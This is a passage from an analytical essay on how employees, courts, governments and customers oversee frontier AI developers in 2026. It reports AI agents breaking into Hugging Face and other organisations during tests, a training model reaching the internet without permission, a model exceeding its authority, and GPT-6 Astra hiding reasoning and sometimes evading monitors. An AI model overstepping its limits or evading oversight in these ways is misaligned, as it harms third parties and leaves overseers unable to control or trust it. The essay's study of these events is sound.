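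Part of OpenAI's record supports the researchers' case. In April 2024 the company dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner says the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. But OpenAI had also tolerated a lot of open criticism. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so. OpenAI's chief scientist had signed "Pacing the Frontier" too, so Wang is unlikely to have lost her job just for signing it.

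Both sides could be partly right, since the researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in a less troublesome employee. OpenAI's investigators also questioned other employees, so the SSC could ask whether any of them had used Signal with outsiders and what happened to those who had. It could compare those cases without technical knowledge of AI.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other staff. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise concerns or speak to outsiders. To illustrate with invented numbers, if ten researchers notice a danger and each would independently report it with probability 30%, the board has a 97% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each person's probability to 5%, the board's chance falls to 40%. If only two researchers know about the danger, the same fear cuts the board's chance from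 51% to about 10%. A board is therefore least likely to hear about a danger when staff are afraid and few of them know about it, as may happen with a secret model design.

### Legal protection for staff who speak up

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives AI safety staff the most specific protection in the United States. Developers of the most capable models may not stop employees from reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to address the problem, or punish them for doing so. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and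 convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least every quarter. The reports give a lay board some information that the chief executive has not selected, although the company runs the channel.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer like Coxon, who worked on pretraining, would probably fall outside it. It does not cover contractors. The act defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident, and a gradual loss of monitorability may be hard to fit under that definition. The act does not protect disclosures to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR. Korbak and Balesni would probably have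 to rely on concerns they had raised inside OpenAI, and show that raising them contributed to their dismissal.

Older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a superior, but a dangerous release may be legal. Anthropic's stock market listing brought its staff under federal rules that protect employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. These rules would protect someone who reported that the company had misled investors about safety, but not someone who thought a risk was too high even though the company had described it honestly. In the European Union, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act was due to start in August 2026.

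None of these American protections compensates a safety researcher in advance for lost shares, and a lawsuit can take years. New York City's council is considering a bill that would give whistleblowers part of any fines recovered from AI companies, according to Cattan and Nahmias (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to testify at NYC hearing on AI*. The bill would reward only reports that lead to a fine.

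### When staff pressure worked

| Case | Size and unity | Financial interest | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | About 5% of staff, agreed on one contract | Small for most signatories | End a named contract and renounce war technology | Google let the contract lapse; its weapons pledge lasted under seven years |
| Exit agreements | A few former staff | Their earned shares were at risk | Drop specific clauses | OpenAI dropped them within days |
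| "Right to Warn" | 13 people from three companies | Some risked pay or future work | Four general principles | California later required an anonymous channel; the letter's influence is unclear |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Over 1,000 people who disagreed about when to slow down | Large shareholdings, but signing cost little | Government support for future tools | Two companies endorsed it; it asked them for nothing |
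| Coxon's resignation | One person, with public support from a senior colleague | He gave up unvested shares | No specific change at Anthropic | Wide attention; Amodei published a plan four days later |
| The dismissed researchers' letter | Three people | They had already lost their jobs | Outside assessors, monitorability and clear rules | OpenAI agreed in words; the promise on assessors came before the letter |

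The clearest successes came when staff asked for one specific thing that their leaders could grant without giving up much. The size of the group mattered less. A few former employees got OpenAI to change its contracts, while "Pacing the Frontier" drew more than a thousand signatures but committed no company to anything. Requests like these may be easier to win because leaders don't mind granting them, so these cases are weak evidence of what staff could achieve on a major release.

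Employees have won one major demand, Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's CEO in 2023. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and many stood to gain financially from his return. A walkout to stop a dangerous release would start without these advantages. Researchers disagree about how much danger is too much, a delay could lower the value of their shares, and most of the companies that could hire all of them are building similar models.

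Leaving can even add to the race, as it did when former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic and gave OpenAI another competitor.

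## What have governments, courts and customers obtained?

A government can refuse a company a permission it needs or shut it out of a market, whereas employees can withhold only their own work. American officials have used these powers both for and against safety limits. Two state attorneys general kept a nonprofit in charge of OpenAI. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop restrictions on military use of its models.

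### The attorneys general and OpenAI

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on 9 October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a different plan, under which the business would become a public benefit corporation but the nonprofit would still control it. Jennings announced on 28 October 2025 that she would not object, and Bonta's office set out its own terms in a memorandum dated 27 October.

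Under the first plan, the company's directors would presumably have had only the ordinary duty to balance profit against the public benefit. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the nonprofit, so it would probably have lost its authority over releases unless the company chose to keep it. The approved plan preserved the nonprofit's control of the board and the SSC's veto, and required directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety questions.

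The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. The department was describing its own success, and OpenAI also faced pressure from others. Elon Musk was suing to stop the conversion, and in April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions", but by then the company had already dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general probably mattered most, because OpenAI could hardly complete the deal while they objected. The critics may have made it easier for them to keep objecting.

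The power to halt releases was not a new concession. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) traces the SSC's authority to a decision of the nonprofit's board in September 2024. The two offices made sure that the committee stayed with the nonprofit and that a contract with the company secured its right of approval. They also obtained several less noticed commitments:

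- The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives whatever safety information the directors receive.
- By late October 2026, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors had to be someone who did not also sit on the company's board.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of management, and only independent directors may sit on the committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations.
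- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. This is more than Delaware law requires.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

The last commitment could help the SSC a good deal, because the nonprofit could use it to have researchers repeat a test for the committee. But those researchers would still work for the company and might worry about embarrassing their managers.

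The two offices also kept some powers of their own:

| Event | What the attorneys general can do |
|---|---|
| A change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, or a move out of California | California gets 21 days' written notice with all material facts, and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense |
| A material change to the SSC's authority | California gets advance notice, with no fixed period |
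| Other significant changes in corporate governance | Delaware gets advance notice |
| Ordinary business | California can meet senior company staff every quarter and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year |
| A dispute over California's terms | Either side can go to court in San Francisco |
| The release of a model | The terms provide for no notice or approval |

A notice period gives an attorney general time to go to court, but no veto. The terms also protect OpenAI's structure much better than they protect any particular safety decision. If the SSC approved a dangerous release without asking questions, neither office would necessarily know. The attorneys general are lay overseers too, and Bonta's office said it relied solely on information and assurances from OpenAI.

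Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, which counts against this claim, but his reinstatement within days partly supports it. A published case of the SSC delaying a release against management's wishes would be stronger evidence against it.

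### Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI about $44 million between 2016 and 2020. He first sued in February 2024, accusing Altman and the company of breaking their founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety and the public good. He took the dispute to federal court that August. He asked the court to block the restructuring, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch. In April 2026, shortly before the trial, he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity and that the court remove Altman from the board.

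The second request would have let a court do what the directors had failed to do in 2023. The court never reached it, because on 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI's leaders broke their promises. The trial would have settled little about safety in any case, because the judge excluded the question of whether AI threatens human survival.

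Musk was also an awkward representative of the public interest because he owns a competing developer, xAI. OpenAI countersued, alleging that he was trying to slow it down for his own benefit, and Bonta declined to join his case. The lawsuit's clearest result was sworn testimony from OpenAI's leaders and former directors about the events of 2023. It may also have contributed to OpenAI's decision to abandon its first plan, but the attorneys general were pressing for the same thing.

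### The White House accord and state audit laws

The federal government has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the most capable models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a one-page accord. The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers:

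1. Controls during training and use that track how models behave in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes them when they don't.
3. An outside auditor that checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that reads both sets of reports and enforces repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can formally enforce it. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. The White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. For the fourth layer, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes a softer commitment that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January.

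An auditor who reports to directors would give them a source of information besides management. The accord could bring the most change at Google and Meta, whose boards have reviewed AI risk mainly through general audit committees. A committee that can enforce repairs would also have more power than Anthropic's safety and risk committee is known to have.

The auditor also checks only whether controls work, not whether a model should be released, so it could truthfully approve the controls around a model that was too dangerous to sell. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter rules about who may do it, but the problem is real, because an auditor has a reason to be agreeable if the developer can choose, pay and replace it.

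States have also started to legislate, with Illinois moving to require outside audits and California to register auditors. California's transparency act, which also protects safety staff who report dangers, requires large developers to publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. Legal duties are harder for companies to drop than promises made at the White House. But registered auditors, much like lay directors, may see only what the company chooses to show them.

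### Anthropic and the Department of War

The US military began using Claude in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026) reports that the Pentagon approached Anthropic in autumn 2025 about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, an internal AI platform. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited customers from using its models to carry out mass surveillance of Americans or build autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the terms to permit "all lawful uses" instead, and Anthropic refused.

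The department threatened to cancel Anthropic's contracts and name the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and then did both. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, applied the label and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

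The cancelled contract was worth an estimated $200 million, about 1% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on contractors was a much bigger threat, because many large American companies do some work for the military and might have had to choose between the military and Anthropic.

The department had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported. On 27 August she permanently blocked the designation under the first law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process, but MeriTalk notes that she left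 the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court heard the challenge under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

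The two rulings differ mainly because they apply different laws. The first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person" who might manipulate a system, which the majority held requires no hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The judges relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and partly on Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would breach its terms. A model that refused to cooperate during combat could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

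Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, but bases this forecast on a small sample, the three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

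For now, the department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts and tell contractors to remove Claude from work they do for it. Contractors can still use Claude for other work, and other agencies can use it too. The department said in the autumn that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said more narrowly on CNBC on 20 November that it did not use Claude for "war activities" or its supply chain (remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a broader set of refusals than the two at the centre of the dispute.

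Other companies reacted in different ways. OpenAI hurried to sign its own agreement with the department, without the constraints Anthropic had sought. Several trade associations backed Anthropic in court, and CCIA, a technology industry lobby group, called September's ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic. Other investors were less worried, judging by Anthropic's valuation in May.

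The department appears to have failed to change Anthropic's restrictions, but it changed which models the military uses and found a supplier willing to accept fewer limits. If Anthropic's restrictions were meant to prevent certain uses of AI, and not just of Claude, its refusal may have achieved little directly. The refusal did force a public argument about those uses, which a quiet concession would have avoided.

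The department has a reasonable case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Voters can also remove a president but not Anthropic's founders. These points support buying from another supplier, but they do little to justify a ban on contractors' unrelated business. The two restrictions also raise different questions. A developer may know more than a minister or a judge about whether its model is reliable enough to run a weapon without a person, since that question is partly technical. But Anthropic's engineers have no special authority on the political question of whether the state should monitor its citizens with AI.

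The appeals court's reasoning could affect developers other than Anthropic. The majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Training a model to refuse some requests is one of the main ways developers make it safer. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans. Developers that want military work therefore have a reason to impose fewer restrictions. If the ruling has this effect, other developers will probably start removing restrictions on military use from their terms, although some might do so simply to win contracts, regardless of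 the ruling.

### What customers have changed

The Department of War was both a government body and a customer of Anthropic, and their dealings include one of the few documented cases of a buyer changing how a model behaves. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the appeals court cited by the time the court ruled. Anthropic may have considered these refusals mistakes anyway, so the case is weak evidence that a customer can make a developer accept more risk.

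It is hard to find cases in which a private customer's demand led a developer to delay, restrict or test a model, though customers may have obtained such changes in confidential contracts. Military contractors stopped using Claude because the department instructed them to, not because of their own judgement about its safety.

Private customers have the means to apply pressure. Anthropic's five largest customers each provide about 5% of its revenue, on average. At the third quarter's rate, that is roughly $840 million per customer each quarter, more than four times the estimated value of the whole military contract. A bank that spent this much could ask to see the outside auditor's report before renewing.

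A business customer such as a bank has more reason to ask about risks to itself than about dangers to other people. It will notice if a model leaks its data or gives its staff wrong answers, and it can switch to another developer. If a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital, the bank loses nothing directly. Customers are therefore likely to press developers for reliability and confidentiality, which sometimes make a model safer for everyone. They may also press for fewer refusals, because a model that turns down legitimate work inconveniences them.

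## Did outside oversight cause the pauses and cancelled releases of 2026?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each stopped or delayed planned work, citing safety as a reason. Employees, politicians and journalists were pressing for more caution at the same time. But the incidents behind this pressure also alarmed the companies' own staff, so a company that paused after a protest might have done so anyway. The order of events helps to separate the two explanations, as does comparing companies whose leaders answer to very different overseers.

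### The incidents and what the companies stopped

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible and that it was tightening controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

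Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, one level above its earlier models. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that approved organisations got it first and paying subscribers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI accepted that this restriction would prevent some legitimate work by people defending computer systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's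 most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet without permission. A monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began checking the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Three days later Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

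Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during faulty tests dating back to April. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Meta also had an incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In mid-September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

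| Decision and date | Who decided, according to the company | Outside pressure beforehand | Internal finding beforehand | Most plausible explanation other than outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (announced 18 August) | "We"; OpenAI names no person or committee | Hugging Face's disclosure; probably the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | OpenAI traced the attack to its own models | It could not safely train on systems its models had just broken out of |
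| OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra, then restricts it (7 August to 3 September) | Under its framework, OpenAI's leaders, on internal advice and with SSC oversight | The letter, a senator's call for a pause, critical press reports | Astra might have reached, and then did reach, the Critical level | The framework already required stronger safeguards at that level |
| OpenAI pauses work with tools on its top models (by 25 September) | "We"; OpenAI names no person or committee | A Senate probe, Dario Amodei's plan for slowing down, a UN meeting | A model reached the internet during training | The new safeguards had failed to contain a model |
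| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | OpenAI names no one; its later general account gives the SSC an oversight role | The same as for the September pause | The model exceeded its authority in tests | Customers would not want an agent that ignores instructions |
| Anthropic halts some tests and training (reported 31 August) | Anthropic; no person or committee publicly identified | OpenAI's incident and the reaction to it | Its models had broken into three organisations | It needed to repair faulty tests before running more |
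| Meta delays a Muse model (disclosed by 15 September) | Meta; Zuckerberg, who controls most of its votes, disclosed it | The same public debate | Safety and security concerns, without details | The product was not ready |

### What came first

OpenAI imposed its first restrictions in July, before employees published "Pacing the Frontier" on the 28th. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its most capable models on research tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored this work task by task. Hugging Face was the only outsider known to be pressing OpenAI at that point, and it was a victim with evidence from its own systems, not an overseer.

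The two-week training pause is harder to date. OpenAI wrote about it on 18 August as a past event, so it had probably begun by about 4 August. That would be before both OpenAI's 7 August warning about Astra and Senator Bernie Sanders's call to pause development of the most powerful models, which Fraza's *OpenAI призупинила тестування штучного інтелекту через нові ризики* places about a week before the announcement. The Hugging Face incident is therefore the likely trigger. The employees' letter could have contributed, though it contained no demands on OpenAI.

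OpenAI has been inconsistent about the cause of the pause. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). But its own post that day listed the Hugging Face incident as one of two developments behind the slowdown, and in September it said it had paused training after the incident to make its systems more secure. The dates are better evidence than OpenAI's explanations, because a company might prefer to describe a pause as a precaution rather than a response to a problem.

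Outside pressure more likely influenced how OpenAI presented the pause. OpenAI announced it a day after an unfavourable *Financial Times* report about its safety staff, and Forlini points out that the company used the letter's word, "pacing". Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

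OpenAI had a written basis for restricting Astra before the summer. It first published its safety framework in December 2023, and the version in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks of a Critical model during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra was at that level, it had to stop any work that lacked those safeguards or break its own rule. It released Astra 27 days after the first warning, a short delay for the model it considered its most dangerous. Outsiders may deserve some indirect credit if earlier criticism helped persuade OpenAI to adopt the framework. The 2023 version appeared weeks after Altman's dismissal and return, but the timing alone is weak evidence of why OpenAI wrote it.

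September provides the best evidence for outside influence. After its models broke into another company in July, OpenAI temporarily restricted research and partly paused training. In September, its staff were investigating within 18 minutes and no break-in at another company is known to have resulted, but OpenAI announced a very broad pause. Between the two responses, Senator Josh Hawley had opened a probe of OpenAI, Dario Amodei had published his plan for slowing the industry down, and Sam Altman had promised the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down unilaterally again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). After that speech, a weak response to a new incident would have been embarrassing.

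The pause also has a good internal explanation. The September model got out after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its safeguards, which gave engineers reason to doubt their repairs. Hawley's probe had been open for more than a week without leading to a pause, but the pause came within five days of the new incident. News organisations disagree about the trigger. The Press Trust of India tied the pause to the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press tied it to OpenAI's discovery that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. If the Associated Press is right, OpenAI had another reason to worry about how officials would react.

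### Would the companies have paused anyway?

Suppose a developer pauses after an incident with probability p when outsiders are pressing it, and with probability q when they are not. If pressure never discourages a pause, the chance that a particular pause needed the pressure is

(p − q) / p.

As an invented example, if a company had a 95% chance of pausing under outside pressure and an 80% chance without it, pressure would have made the difference in about 16% of the pauses that followed it. If the chance without pressure were only 30%, the share would be about 68%. The answer depends mostly on what the company would have done without pressure, which outsiders cannot observe.

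For the August pause, q was probably high. OpenAI had urgent practical reasons to stop, because continuing would have meant running powerful models on systems that had just failed to contain them. Another attack could also have led to lawsuits or driven away customers. However, Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety, so it had no record of pausing without pressure. It had also never faced an incident like this one or suspected that a model was at the Critical level.

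Comparing the companies provides a little evidence. Meta delayed a model even though nobody can remove Zuckerberg, so a threat of dismissal is not necessary for a delay. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust was decisive at either company. But all three companies faced the same public debate, so the comparison cannot rule out pressure from politicians, customers or their own staff. Zuckerberg also mentioned the delay while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present it as proof that companies can regulate themselves.

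How much the company gave up also matters, because one that only wanted to look careful would choose a pause that disrupted little of its work. Experts estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the July attack, Forlini reports, which is very little for a company of its size. Other measures were a greater burden. OpenAI said its new monitoring added overhead equal to roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. Its president, Greg Brockman, said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today. Both figures come from the company, but they describe a lot to give up just for good publicity.

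### What the safety committee did

Formally, the SSC has the final say on OpenAI's releases, but management normally decides first. Under the framework, a group of OpenAI's leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. Senior leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC oversees these decisions.

OpenAI has disclosed little about the SSC's part in 2026. On 21 July it said it was regularly briefing the SSC on the new controls and their effects. In a later update to the same notice, OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It did not mention the SSC when it announced the Astra warning on 7 August, the training pause on 18 August, the Critical rating on 1 September or the release on 3 September. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, says that the advisory group may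 review decisions of this kind and that the SSC oversees them. The SSC does not appear to have commented publicly on the pauses.

Its silence is compatible with a good deal of influence, because managers who expect a veto may never propose a release, and a committee can ask for a delay in private. But the committee may equally have heard about each decision only after management made it. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing the date on which the SSC first discussed each pause and whether management had already decided. For GPT-6.1 Astra, it could also say whether anyone had recommended release before the company shelved the model.

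On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that there was now "a meaningful risk" of AI capabilities accelerating so fast that people permanently lose control of them. He put the chance at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion, and he listed slowing development among the things a developer can do alone.

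Christiano asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify, and said his joining neither endorsed nor criticised its safety practices. He did not mention any recusals. His appointment makes the SSC less of a lay body, because he can question safety tests on technical grounds.

Christiano arrived six days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, so he could not have voted on it. The September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra both came within three weeks of his joining, but each followed a specific internal finding, and no public evidence connects him to either. The attorneys general may have influenced his appointment more than the summer's incidents did. Their terms required OpenAI to have, by late October, another director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano described joining only that board, so he may meet this requirement. If so, state officials created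 the vacancy, but they did not require OpenAI to fill it with an expert so worried about its work.

### Evidence that points the other way

While OpenAI was tightening its controls, it also reorganised the people who assessed its most serious risks. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and called the change streamlining before a stock market listing. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). It said separate leaders for research on hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and AI that improves itself all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report.

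Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular dangers, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether a central team remains. This matters to the SSC because lay directors benefit from one group that combines evidence about different dangers and can tell them when the total danger looks too high. If the newspaper is right about the motive, the change partly fits Stein's prediction that, before raising money, managers cut what investors cannot see. But the prediction requires that OpenAI reduced its safety work, and nobody has shown that it did.

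OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra although the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI defended the release on the grounds that these tests were artificial, that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the earlier model, and that the company had added more monitoring. This defense is reasonable, but it relies partly on monitoring a model that had become better at evading it. Any outside pressure for caution in early September did not stop the release.

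By November, OpenAI's leaders were disagreeing about safety in public. In an interview published on 18 November, Altman and Brockman agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). The same month, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reported that the president's plans were leading to a confrontation over safety. OpenAI had restricted Astra because of its hacking ability, but that ability was also becoming a product. The leaders' disagreement makes it harder to assume that OpenAI would have paused regardless of what outsiders did. It could also help the SSC learn more, since executives who disagree have a reason to tell the committee what their opponents leave out.

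### Investigations, and what has resumed

Most official scrutiny became public after the companies had begun to act. Hawley's probe into the Hugging Face breach began in the second week of September. On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. On 5 October, New York City's council heard from developers and recently departed employees. Hawley's probe and the council hearing came too late to have caused the August pauses. The commission's investigation is a possible exception, because Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed the July attack. If the companies knew about it then, they were under official pressure earlier than the public record suggests.

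None of the inquiries is known to have led to a penalty or an order to stop work. They may have more effect on how developers handle the next incident, because investigators can demand internal records, and managers who expect this have a reason to write down why they continued or stopped.

OpenAI's own work has largely continued. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. By the end of October it was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs, which implies that some were under way again, although it does not appear to have announced that the September pause had fully ended. According to the list of posts in OpenAI's *Safety*, it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a product for security work, on 5 November and Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on 9 November. GPT-6.1 Astra was still on hold, according to OpenAI's account of 18 November.

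On 30 November, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and a rule that developers must show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI treats as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. The company promised to publish its perplexity figures over time, Free Press Journal reports. OpenAI also said it had paused work in September "at a real competitive cost" and often made safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

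Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that shares the essay's title, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair to the extent that the limits can rise as confidence in safeguards grows, and developers have an interest in being confident. But OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models, and OpenAI could fail that test. GPT-6 Astra would have been a difficult case because it was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

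### Pandering and concealment

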